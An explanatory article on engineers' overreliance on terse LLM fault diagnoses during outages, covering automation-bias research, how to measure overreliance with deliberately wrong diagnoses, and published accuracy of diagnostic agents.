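# Short AI diagnoses and overreliance in engineering work under time pressure

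## What a short AI diagnosis asks of an engineer under time pressure

A diagnostic aid names the likely cause of a technical fault for a person who decides what to do about it. Pilots have worked with such aids for decades. Newer ones feed logs, measurements and records of recent changes to a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, which writes the diagnosis. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 of these newer systems in software operations and found that 14 only gave advice, six could also gather data for themselves and two could change the running service. So an engineer usually still makes the decision, often while customers wait, and how well she can make it depends partly on what the diagnosis contains.

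The following incident is invented. At 14:02 a team puts a new version of a payment service on half of its servers. At 14:10 card payments begin to fail. The on-call engineer, whose turn it is to answer alarms, opens the team's chat channel and finds a message from the diagnostic aid:

> Root cause: the 14:02 deployment. Roll it back.

To roll back is to return to the previous version. She has a few minutes before the failure becomes expensive.

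From those words she learns which change the aid identifies as the cause and which action it recommends. She can confirm in seconds that a deployment took place at 14:02, and a change made eight minutes before a failure is a plausible cause. But she cannot tell whether the aid read the error logs or only matched the time of the deployment to the time of the failure. She also cannot tell whether it ruled out other causes, how often it is right in similar cases, or whether the old version will still run, since the new one may have altered the database.

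Two different faults could produce exactly the same message from the aid. In the deployment case, the new version never discards old objects from memory, so the service becomes very slow and payments time out. In the certificate case, the deployment is harmless, but the certificate that the service uses to prove its identity to the card processor expired at 14:10. Rolling back will then take ten minutes and leave payments failing.

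In Zhao and colleagues' example of the memory fault, memory fills up, the program stalls while it tries to free some, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service then resends the calls, and the extra traffic slows everything further until an alarm goes off. The engineer cannot see the fault directly because the alarm is a symptom several steps away from it. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. Restarting the service would shorten the delays for a while but leave the fault in place.

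A report like the aid's message, which states the cause and perhaps the action without reasons, evidence or uncertainty, is *verdict only*.

### Accepting, rejecting and trusting

The engineer can accept the diagnosis or reject it, and the diagnosis can be right or wrong.

| | She rolls back | She looks for another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment case (diagnosis right) | Payments recover | Underreliance: she searches elsewhere while the faulty version keeps running |
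| Certificate case (diagnosis wrong) | Overreliance: ten minutes gone, payments still failing | She finds the expired certificate and renews it |

Overreliance is accepting the aid's output when it is wrong, and experimenters measure it as the share of wrong diagnoses that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting the output when it is right. In the deployment case, a successful rollback does not prove good judgement, because an engineer who never opened the logs would roll back with the same result as one who checked them first. Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well but are merely complying with it. Because overreliance can be observed only when the aid is wrong, experimenters often plant wrong diagnoses.

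*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is a behaviour. An engineer can therefore over-rely on an aid without trusting it too much. They may think the aid mediocre and still roll back as it suggests, because time is short and rolling back is the easiest thing to try. Lee and See also mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether a report format is safe.

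The engineer would benefit from calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the aid's actual chance of being right in the case at hand. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time when it can read all the logs and 40% of the time when some are missing. An engineer who always puts its chance of being right at about 80% may be correct on average, but her estimate is far too high when logs are missing. She lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which trust follows differences in capability. To get it, she would need to know whether the logs were complete, which a verdict-only message leaves out.

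### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of information. An engineer shows this bias if she would have opened the error log first without an aid but leaves it closed when she has one. The concept comes from aviation research in the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues. In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on part of that work, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, either without verifying it or despite contrary signs, such as rolling back in the certificate case. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, for example if the engineer in that case also overlooked unpaid orders piling up in a queue that was about to overflow.

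In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they responded to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the instruments were always accurate but the monitor was not. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by the gauges or the map, and students followed 3.92 of them on average.

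Students still did better with the monitor, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 without it. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They gave that estimate after the task, having had a chance to notice mistakes, so it may understate what they believed during it. Even so, heavy reliance alongside modest trust is hard to explain if overreliance is just excessive trust. It is unclear how far these results apply to an outage, because the students had to attend to a joystick throughout and their gauges were always accurate, whereas an engineer's logs can be incomplete.

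In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so engineers who are asked after an outage whether they checked the diagnosis may also misremember.

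Skitka considered two reasons why people might follow a wrong instruction when the right information is in front of them. They may never look at it, or they may look and discount what they see. Putting evidence next to the diagnosis in a report can help an engineer who would not have looked for it, but does much less for one who would see it and believe the aid anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, made attention central to their explanation. They reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, in which people monitor an automated task poorly because manual tasks compete for their attention, and argued that the two overlap. By their account, automation bias affects both novices and experts, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. An engineer who is also answering her manager and drafting a notice to customers has similar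 competing demands on her attention.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, extend the account to current AI systems, drawing on 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They find that workload, time pressure, task complexity and difficulty verifying the output all increase overreliance. They rate expertise among the strongest protections, a more hopeful view than Parasuraman and Manzey's. The two views can both be true. In one of the 35 studies, on mammograms, automation bias affected radiologists at every level of experience, but the inexperienced ones made more commission errors.

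Three of the studies Romeo and Conti discuss dispute that automation bias is a distinct phenomenon. Experts in those studies accepted recommendations that agreed with their prior judgement and doubted the rest, which is ordinary confirmation bias. On that view, an engineer who already suspected the deployment rolls it back because the aid agrees with her. Romeo and Conti answer that confirmation bias does not explain why some people, including some doctors, express doubts about AI advice but follow it even when it is wrong.

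Almost none of this research studied engineers. The tasks in Romeo and Conti's 35 studies include reading X-rays, choosing job candidates and classifying aircraft, but none involves an engineer diagnosing a technical fault. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. These findings therefore probably predict the direction of the effect during an outage better than its size.

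### Three meanings of "terse"

Someone who complains that a diagnosis is too terse may mean that it has few words, that it hides the reasoning, or that it leaves out how sure the aid is. The message about the 14:02 deployment has all of these faults at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Compare an invented alternative for the deployment case:

> Probably the 14:02 deployment (about 70%). Only servers on the new version are failing. Not checked: the card processor connection.

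That diagnosis is twenty words long and contains a piece of evidence, a probability and an admitted gap. It leaves out the *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text that a language model may produce before its answer, which can run to pages. The evidence is useful because it would look different if the diagnosis were wrong. An expired certificate stops both old and new servers. A fluent full page on how deployments tend to cause outages could contain no evidence about this outage.

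Designers of working systems already aim for something like the twenty-word version. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, describe an aid that posts its diagnoses in the chat channel where engineers handle incidents. Its prompt requires the model to cite the retrieved data by reference number, list the signals it could not obtain and write "Unknown" where evidence is absent. The aid named the correct cause of all ten faults the researchers introduced, and the six on-call engineers they interviewed trusted its diagnoses more than its recommended fixes. Because the aid was never wrong about the cause, the study cannot show whether the format would help anyone catch a wrong diagnosis. *JustDiag!* (2026), which describes a diagnosis engine that displays evidence, alternatives and uncertainty, cautions that over-trust could still spread incorrect diagnoses.

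Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length and stated uncertainty of the explanations that accompanied a model's answers. Less confident wording made people less confident in the answer. Longer explanations made them more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Two opposed predictions

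That last result is hard to reconcile with the obvious view of verdict-only reports, which is that a bare verdict raises overreliance because it takes away what the engineer needs to catch an error. This view could be called the checking prediction. The opposite view, the persuasion prediction, is that removing explanations should lower the number of wrong diagnoses people accept, because explanations make an answer convincing whether or not it is right.

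There is some evidence that more detail helps people check an AI's output, and some that it persuades them to accept output that is wrong. Romeo and Conti describe a personnel-selection experiment in which some people saw a single AI-generated matching score and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those with the single score spent less time examining the initial levels of the display, although their decisions were not significantly worse. Explanations have also reduced overreliance in some experiments, but according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), for this to happen, verifying the AI's output has to be easy relative to solving the task alone. As evidence of persuasion, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that six of the people who reviewed an AI agent's work accepted a wrong outcome and explained that the process had seemed reasonable.

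A fair test would give comparable engineers the same set of diagnoses, some of them wrong, under the same deadline. Half the engineers would see only the verdict, and half would also see an explanation. The checking prediction is right if the engineers who see only the verdict accept more of the wrong diagnoses, and the persuasion prediction is right if they accept fewer. The test would also need to count how many correct diagnoses each group accepts, because an explanation that reduces acceptance of right and wrong diagnoses equally makes engineers warier without making them better at telling the two apart.

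Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test in which high-school graduates judged AI answers to hard science and mathematics questions. People who saw a one-sided explanation, which argued only for the answer, accepted slightly more of the wrong answers than people who saw the bare answer. The difference was about four percentage points, too small to be reliable with 25 people in each group. They also accepted many more of the right answers, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of all the answers they accepted. Each of these two results fits one of the predictions. A two-sided explanation, which gave the case for and against the answer, did better than the bare answer on both measures.

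The predictions probably concern different content. One kind is an argument for the answer, which persuades the reader, and the other is a fact that would be different if the answer were wrong, which the reader can check. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose questions that their participants could not verify, so checking could do little to help. The on-call engineer is better placed because she can check whether the old servers are failing too, but whether she does so at 14:12, with payments failing, depends on how long the check takes.

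## Testing for overreliance with deliberately wrong diagnoses

Testing whether verdict-only reports lead engineers to accept more wrong diagnoses requires counting the wrong diagnoses they accept. It is easier to measure how often engineers follow the aid, how much they say they trust it, or how many cases they judge correctly, but all three measures can look good even when overreliance is severe.

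### What agreement, trust and accuracy leave out

If an aid is right in 160 of 200 cases, an engineer who accepts the 160 right diagnoses and rejects the 40 wrong ones agrees with it 80% of the time. An engineer who accepts four in five diagnoses regardless of whether they are right has the same agreement rate, but she accepts 128 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide, since someone who accepts all 200 diagnoses unread scores 80% but has an overreliance of 100%. A format can also raise the overall score without helping people catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

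Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of overreliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice, and following advice is overreliance only when the advice is wrong. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) describe frequent confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance, so anyone judging a study should look at how often participants accepted wrong advice, whatever the study calls its main measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance.

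An experimenter therefore has to score correct and wrong diagnoses separately. *Transparent systems, opaque results* does this for an aid that recommended a manoeuvre to the left or the right. People followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones, so they noticed some of the errors but missed more than half.

Scoring this way requires many wrong diagnoses. An aid that is right 95% of the time must produce 3,400 diagnoses to yield 170 wrong ones, and during a live outage nobody knows which ones are wrong. An experimenter who plants the errors can create as many as she needs and knows where they are. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used this design for AI-assisted writing. Three of the projects contained errors. Accepting one of those drafts counted as overreliance, and doubting or correcting an error-free draft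 counted as underreliance.

### Comparing two report formats

Suppose engineers judge the same 200 diagnoses, 160 right and 40 wrong, in two formats. They accept 152 right and 24 wrong diagnoses with format A, and 136 right and 12 wrong with format B. In the formulas below, R and W are the numbers of right and wrong diagnoses shown, and r and w are the numbers of each that engineers accept.

| Measure | Formula | Format A | Format B |
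|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (r + w) / (R + W) | 88% | 74% |
| Overreliance: share of wrong diagnoses accepted | w / W | 60% | 30% |
| Share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong | w / (r + w) | 14% | 8% |
| Underreliance: share of right diagnoses rejected | (R − r) / R | 5% | 15% |
| Correct judgments | (r + W − w) / (R + W) | 84% | 82% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | z(r/R) − z(w/W) | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Bias, c | −½ [z(r/R) + z(w/W)] | −0.95 | −0.26 |

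Format B halves overreliance, yet engineers who use it judge slightly fewer cases correctly, because they also reject three times as many right diagnoses.

The share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong is the chance that an engineer who follows the aid is acting on a mistake. Managers may care most about this number, but it depends heavily on how often the aid is right. If the aid were right 95% of the time and engineers using format A still accepted right and wrong diagnoses at the same rates, the share would drop from 14% to 3% with no change in their judgment.

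Sensitivity and bias come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice. The theory assumes that each diagnosis seems more or less plausible to the engineer, that right ones seem more plausible on average, and that she accepts any that pass some threshold of plausibility. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity is the difference in average plausibility between right and wrong diagnoses, and is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. Bias is negative for someone who tends to accept diagnoses and positive for someone who tends to reject them.

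For format A, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(60%) is 0.25, a difference of 1.39. For format B, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(30%) is −0.52, a difference of 1.56. So engineers using format B are slightly better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones and much less willing to accept any diagnosis. If engineers kept format A's sensitivity but became cautious enough to accept only 85% of right diagnoses, they would accept about 36% of wrong ones. Caution alone would therefore account for about 24 points of the 30-point fall in overreliance. The gain in sensitivity may not be real, because with only 40 wrong diagnoses per format, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.17. Chance would rarely halve the number of wrong diagnoses accepted, however.

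A format that makes engineers more cautious may still be the better choice. With format B, engineers accept 12 fewer wrong diagnoses than with format A, but they also reject 16 more right ones. Format B is therefore better if accepting a wrong diagnosis does more than 1.33 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. If the aid were right 95% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the damage would have to be more than 6.3 times as great. Choosing between the formats therefore requires knowing how often the aid is wrong.

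Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation in terms of payoff. They compare people's payoff with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and loss from following it in the wrong cases. In an experiment they reanalysed, which used law-school admission questions, people had followed the AI more often than was ideal. This reduced their payoff only slightly, and most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

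Guo and colleagues also object to judging reliance only by whether the AI was right. On their reasoning, an engineer who accepts a diagnosis with a 90% chance of being right, when her own guess has a 40% chance, has decided sensibly even if the diagnosis proves wrong. Zero overreliance is therefore the wrong target for an aid whose errors can't be detected from the evidence.

### What the engineer would have concluded alone

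An engineer who blames the deployment in the certificate case may have been misled by the aid, or she may have suspected the deployment anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these possibilities by asking people for a judgment before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person began wrong, received right advice and switched to it ÷ all cases in which the person began wrong and received right advice.
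- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person began right, received wrong advice and kept to her own answer ÷ all cases in which the person began right and received wrong advice.

Suppose that engineers using format A first named the true cause in 20 of the 40 cases where the aid was wrong, and kept to it in 12. Their relative self-reliance is 60%. In the other eight cases, they gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one, and Schemmer and colleagues would count only these as overreliance. The engineers accepted 24 wrong diagnoses in total, but in the remaining 16 they had not named the true cause to begin with. If they also began wrong in 50 of the 160 cases where the aid was right, and switched to its diagnosis in 42, their relative AI reliance is 84%.

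Those 16 cases matter in an outage. An engineer who starts with no idea, accepts the deployment as the cause and spends ten minutes on a useless rollback does as much harm as one who abandons a correct hunch. The ratios help to explain overreliance, but they do not replace the share of wrong diagnoses that engineers accept.

The two-step procedure also changes the task, since an on-call engineer does not normally write down her own diagnosis before reading the aid's. People seem reluctant to change a judgment they have already made. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When advice contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues found a similar pattern when people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. A test that asks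 for a judgment first may therefore understate how much engineers will rely on a diagnosis that they read before forming a view.

A separate group working without the aid avoids this problem. If 30% of unaided engineers blame the deployment in the certificate case and 60% of aided engineers do, the aid accounts for 30 percentage points. Berger and colleagues estimate how often people accept advice against their own judgment by dividing such a difference by the share of unaided people who disagreed with the AI. In this example, that is 30 divided by 70, or about 43%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, the unaided group also made mistakes on the questions that the AI got wrong, though significantly fewer than people who saw its suggestions. Without the unaided group, all of the aided group's mistakes on those questions would have looked like overreliance.

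The comparison also helps avoid labeling a result as overreliance too quickly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers did much better than unaided people on questions the model got right, but only as well on questions it got wrong. The paper treats this difference as overreliance. However, people did no worse with the aid than without it, so the result fits an aid that is simply unhelpful when it is wrong.

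### Running the test

Replays of past incidents and faults introduced into a copy of the service both make good test cases, because engineers can use their usual logs and dashboards without risk to customers. The experimenter can prepare pairs of cases, like the deployment and certificate cases, where the same message is right in one and wrong in the other. A wrong diagnosis should come with the explanation the aid would have produced for it, because a careless-looking explanation would reveal the error.

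Engineers must also have some chance of finding the error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If every error in a test is random, the test measures only willingness to accept the AI's diagnoses. The opposite problem arises when the aid is nearly always better than the people. Guo and colleagues found that human judgment could add almost nothing in one of the experiments they reanalysed, which was on fake hotel reviews.

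The experimenter then assigns formats at random. If each engineer uses both formats, on different cases and in random order, the experimenter can compare each engineer's results with the two formats and needs fewer people. But an engineer who learned from a detailed report to check the old servers may keep checking them when she next sees a bare verdict. Giving each engineer only one format avoids this carry-over but requires a larger group.

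Every participant works with the deadline and interruptions of a real outage. Some will ask a colleague or keep looking instead of accepting or rejecting the diagnosis. The experimenter should count those responses separately, because ten more minutes of looking is a serious delay when the diagnosis was right. She should also record the engineer's action and stated cause separately, since an engineer may roll back without believing the diagnosis. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends scoring the parts of a language model's output separately, because such output is often partly right.

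Wrong diagnoses should be rare in the test. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right 86% of the time, but they chose reviews so that half of its advice in the experiment was wrong. This gives a lot of data on how each person responds to errors, but people who see an error in every second case may soon become suspicious. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation makes automation bias more common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a related effect, in which people miss more of the things they are searching for as those things become rarer. A test in which half the diagnoses are wrong will therefore probably show less overreliance than people would have on an aid that errs once in 20 cases. The difference in overreliance between two formats may carry over to real work better than the level does,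 but an error rate of about 10% is a safer basis for estimating either.

Software should log which evidence each engineer opens, and when. Engineers' memories are a poor substitute, since pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator "remembered" cues that had never appeared. But a log cannot show how an engineer interpreted the evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people open information that contradicts the automation and follow the automation anyway. After the session, the experimenter should show each engineer her log and ask what she concluded at each step. The experimenter should also reveal which diagnoses were planted, so that nobody goes back on call believing a false account of how a service fails.

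### How many wrong diagnoses the test needs

Only wrong diagnoses provide information about overreliance, so their number determines how small a difference the test can detect. For two formats with overreliance of p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of wrong-diagnosis trials per format. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. For a fall from 50% to 35%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 166. A slightly more exact version gives 170.

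Those trials have to be independent, but four trials by the same engineer are not, because a careful engineer will tend to be careful in all four. If the correlation between one engineer's trials is 0.2, giving each engineer four trials multiplies the number of trials needed by 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. The test then needs 272 wrong diagnoses per format, or 68 engineers per format and 136 in all. If 10% of the diagnoses are wrong, each engineer would have to work through 40 cases to see four wrong ones. Varying the planted errors also matters, because testing all 136 engineers on the same four errors would reveal little about how they handle others.

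Few organisations have that many engineers to spare. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) reports a field study of an incident-handling agent with one team of eight on-call engineers. If eight engineers each saw four wrong diagnoses, split evenly between two formats, there would be 16 trials per format. Even if all the trials were independent, the test could only detect a fall roughly as large as one from 50% to 10%. A single team can use such a test to find gross failures and to watch what people open before they decide, but comparing two reasonable formats requires several teams or companies.

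Sensitivity is even harder to estimate precisely. To detect the difference between 1.39 and 1.56 in the example, with the same proportion of errors, an experimenter would need nearly 1,400 wrong diagnoses per format. Sensitivity is also hard to calculate for individual engineers. If an engineer rejects all four of her wrong diagnoses, her acceptance rate is zero and z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. Because this would turn zero out of four into 10%, individual scores based on so few trials mean little.

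### Whether long series of trials breed complacency

Experimenters with few participants are tempted to give each of them many cases. Experiments on AI advice often include 20 to 50 tasks, and participants may stop trying partway through. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, tests whether this explains the overreliance that such experiments report.

Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction displayed above the text. The tasks came in ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, while others did one block at a time with at least an hour between blocks. In each group, only some participants saw explanations.

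Participants seemed to put in less effort as they went on. In the single session without explanations, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Overreliance rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points per block, except in short sessions without explanations, where it fell slightly. But short sessions did not reduce overreliance overall, and in one analysis overreliance was higher in short sessions.

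Zhang and colleagues consider the matter unresolved. People may come to trust an AI more over time regardless of how the tasks are arranged, and participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiring. With 47 people in four groups, the study was too small to settle much. Still, it gives reason to doubt that an outage would produce the same amount of overreliance as a 50-task experiment. An on-call engineer might see three diagnoses in a week, each with real consequences, although she may keep seeing them for years.

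A test of report formats can allow for fatigue by limiting each session to perhaps 10 or 20 cases and, for both formats, placing equal numbers of wrong diagnoses early and late in the session. Their exact positions should vary, because an engineer who notices that every fifth diagnosis is wrong will start to look for the next error. The experimenter can then check whether the formats differ in the first few cases, before the engineers tire.

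### Monitoring the aid in use

Once the aid is in service, its errors are no longer planted, and nobody knows at the time which diagnoses are wrong. The team can still save each diagnosis as the engineer saw it, along with what she did, how long she took and which evidence she opened. Days or weeks later, a reviewer compares the diagnosis with the cause found in the incident review and marks it right, wrong or unresolved. The team can then calculate the same measures as in a test.

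Reviewers can easily misjudge whether a diagnosis was correct. A rollback also restarts the servers, which can relieve an unrelated fault for a while, so a recovery in payments after a rollback does not prove that the deployment was the cause. Reviewers should judge each diagnosis from the evidence, preferably without knowing whether the engineer accepted it. They also have to review the diagnoses that engineers rejected. If they review only accepted diagnoses, they can calculate what share of those were wrong, but they cannot measure overreliance because they don't know how many wrong diagnoses engineers rejected.

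Someone has to be responsible for recording the causes of incidents. In the team of eight described in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, updating documentation after an incident was expected but not enforced, and it was a lower priority than fixing active problems. In such a team, many causes would probably go unrecorded, and the recorded ones would tend to come from the easy incidents.

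The sample of wrong diagnoses will be small in any case. If the aid makes 200 diagnoses in a year, ten of them wrong, and engineers accept five of the ten, the true rate of overreliance could plausibly be anywhere between 24% and 76%. With so much uncertainty, a team that waits for this figure to change will take years to notice a problem.

Checking behaviour gives an earlier signal of overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that little checking combined with heavy reliance may indicate overreliance even when the usual measures look fine. A team could track how many diagnoses engineers accept without opening any evidence, and how quickly they accept them. Checking may also decline because engineers have learned which diagnoses they can safely accept. To test this, the team can group past diagnoses by a condition that affects the aid's accuracy, such as whether some logs were missing,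 and compare how often the aid was right in each group with how often engineers accepted its diagnoses. If the aid was far less accurate when logs were missing, but engineers accepted 90% of its diagnoses either way, they have not learned to account for the missing logs.

Wrong AI diagnoses come up too rarely in ordinary service to test for overreliance, but regular drills with planted errors can supply more of them. These drills should use simulated incidents, because a false diagnosis planted in a real outage could prolong it.

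## Finding out how often the aid is wrong, and in what way

How readily an engineer should accept a diagnosis depends on how often the aid is right about the faults her team meets. Suppose the aid recommends a rollback that takes 10 minutes. Without the aid, she would need 15 minutes to find the cause and 10 more to fix it, so the outage would last 25 minutes. If she follows the aid at once, the outage lasts 10 minutes when the diagnosis is right and 35 when it is wrong, because she has to start again. If the aid is right with probability p, the average outage lasts 35 − 25p minutes. Following it is therefore faster on average if it is right more than 40% of the time, provided that a needless rollback does no harm beyond the lost time.

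The chance that the aid is right can differ between types of fault, just as it did between complete and missing logs. Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time when it names a deployment but only 20% of the time when it names a hardware fault, and acting on either diagnosis takes 10 minutes. Outages then last 15 minutes on average when engineers follow a deployment diagnosis, but 30 minutes when they follow a hardware diagnosis, which is longer than if they had ignored the aid.

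### How a diagnostic agent works

Some of the newer aids are agents, in which a language model chooses which data to look at next. An agent can usually query logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (such as memory use over time), and traces (records of a request's path from one service to the next).

In the certificate case, an agent might begin with the payment service's logs and find that payments started failing at 14:10. It hypothesizes that a recent change is responsible, looks up recent changes and finds the 14:02 deployment. It could then check whether servers on the old version are failing too, which would rule out the deployment. If it stops before checking, it reports the deployment as the cause.

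Researchers call this cycle of reasoning, querying and reading the result ReAct. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) compared it with writing a plan first and with giving the model all the alerts and a map of the system at once. Letting models explore did little to help them name the cause, and it made the smallest model much worse. Removing the trace alerts often improved accuracy, apparently because their number obscured rarer signals.

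The order of the search also matters. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) rearranged agents' investigations to run from symptoms towards causes, which improved the models' results by 14% to 70% without adding any new information.

### Error rates in published tests

Three studies from 2026 show how widely accuracy varies. Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 diagnoses on recorded faults from two demonstration applications. They used six models that a company can run on its own machines: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Lu, Fang and colleagues, in *Beyond Fault Localization*, analysed 5,000 investigations of 500 deliberately introduced faults. They tested nine agent designs with Qwen3.5-plus and repeated one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tran, Ha and colleagues, in *CloudIR-Bench*, collected 950 real incident reports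 from five cloud systems and gave eight models only the title and a short summary of each, without logs or metrics. They then checked 375 of the predicted causes by hand.

| Study | Model | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | Qwen 3 (32B), the best of six | Application with 24 components | 31% |
| Riddell and colleagues | Qwen 3 (32B), the best of six | Application with 60 components | 3.5% |
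| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-plus, nine agent designs | 500 introduced faults | 43% to 80% |
| Lu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent design | The same 500 faults | 90% |
| Tran and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a DeepSeek-R1 version | Written summaries of 125 incidents | 26% |

Part of the variation comes from scoring. Riddell and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct only if the model's first choice named both the right component and the right type of fault, whereas Lu and colleagues required only the right service. The difficulty of the fault also matters. With the agent design that Lu and colleagues tried on both models, Qwen's accuracy was 86% when the cause was two steps from the service that raised the alarm and 57% when it was five steps away, while Sonnet's stayed at 86% or above.

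Stronger models than these have since appeared and would probably score higher on the same tests. Older figures are even less useful. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* reported an accuracy of 42% in 2024, which is now only of historical interest.

A team therefore has to measure its own aid. It can start without on-call engineers by testing the aid on past incidents, using only the data that existed when the alarm went off. Tran and colleagues had to edit their incident summaries to delete sentences that gave away the cause, and a team should do the same with its tickets. If the aid is right in 80 of 100 incidents, its true accuracy on such incidents is plausibly between 71% and 87%. If a type of fault occurred only ten times and the aid diagnosed eight correctly, the range would be 49% to 94%.

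A person should judge whether each diagnosis is correct, because automatically comparing the wording can give a wrong answer a high score. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, prevented users from attaching files to support requests. The model instead suggested a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". Its answer still scored well on word overlap because it repeated the symptoms in much the same words as the official account.

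Of the 375 causes that Tran and colleagues checked, only seven matched the true cause precisely, but the model declined to answer for lack of evidence in only 16 cases. An engineer who sees only the verdict would have little warning that the model had nothing more than a summary of the symptoms.

### Correct causes with faulty support

An agent can correctly identify the source of a fault but explain its spread poorly. Lu and colleagues asked each agent to report how the fault had spread, and scored the links it drew between services from 0 to 1, counting both missing and false links against it. When agents had found the right source, no configuration averaged above 0.67 for the links, although the best reached 0.83 for listing the affected services. In the deployment case, an agent might correctly name the payment service but miss that the checkout service is resending calls. The engineer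 would then roll back without knowing why traffic was still heavy afterward.

The cited evidence can also be wrong. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a fault that blocked DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. In one set-up, the model identified the cause in all five runs but cited the wrong evidence each time. Five runs of one fault are weak evidence of how common this is, but an engineer who followed those citations would have looked at the wrong object and might well have rejected a correct diagnosis.

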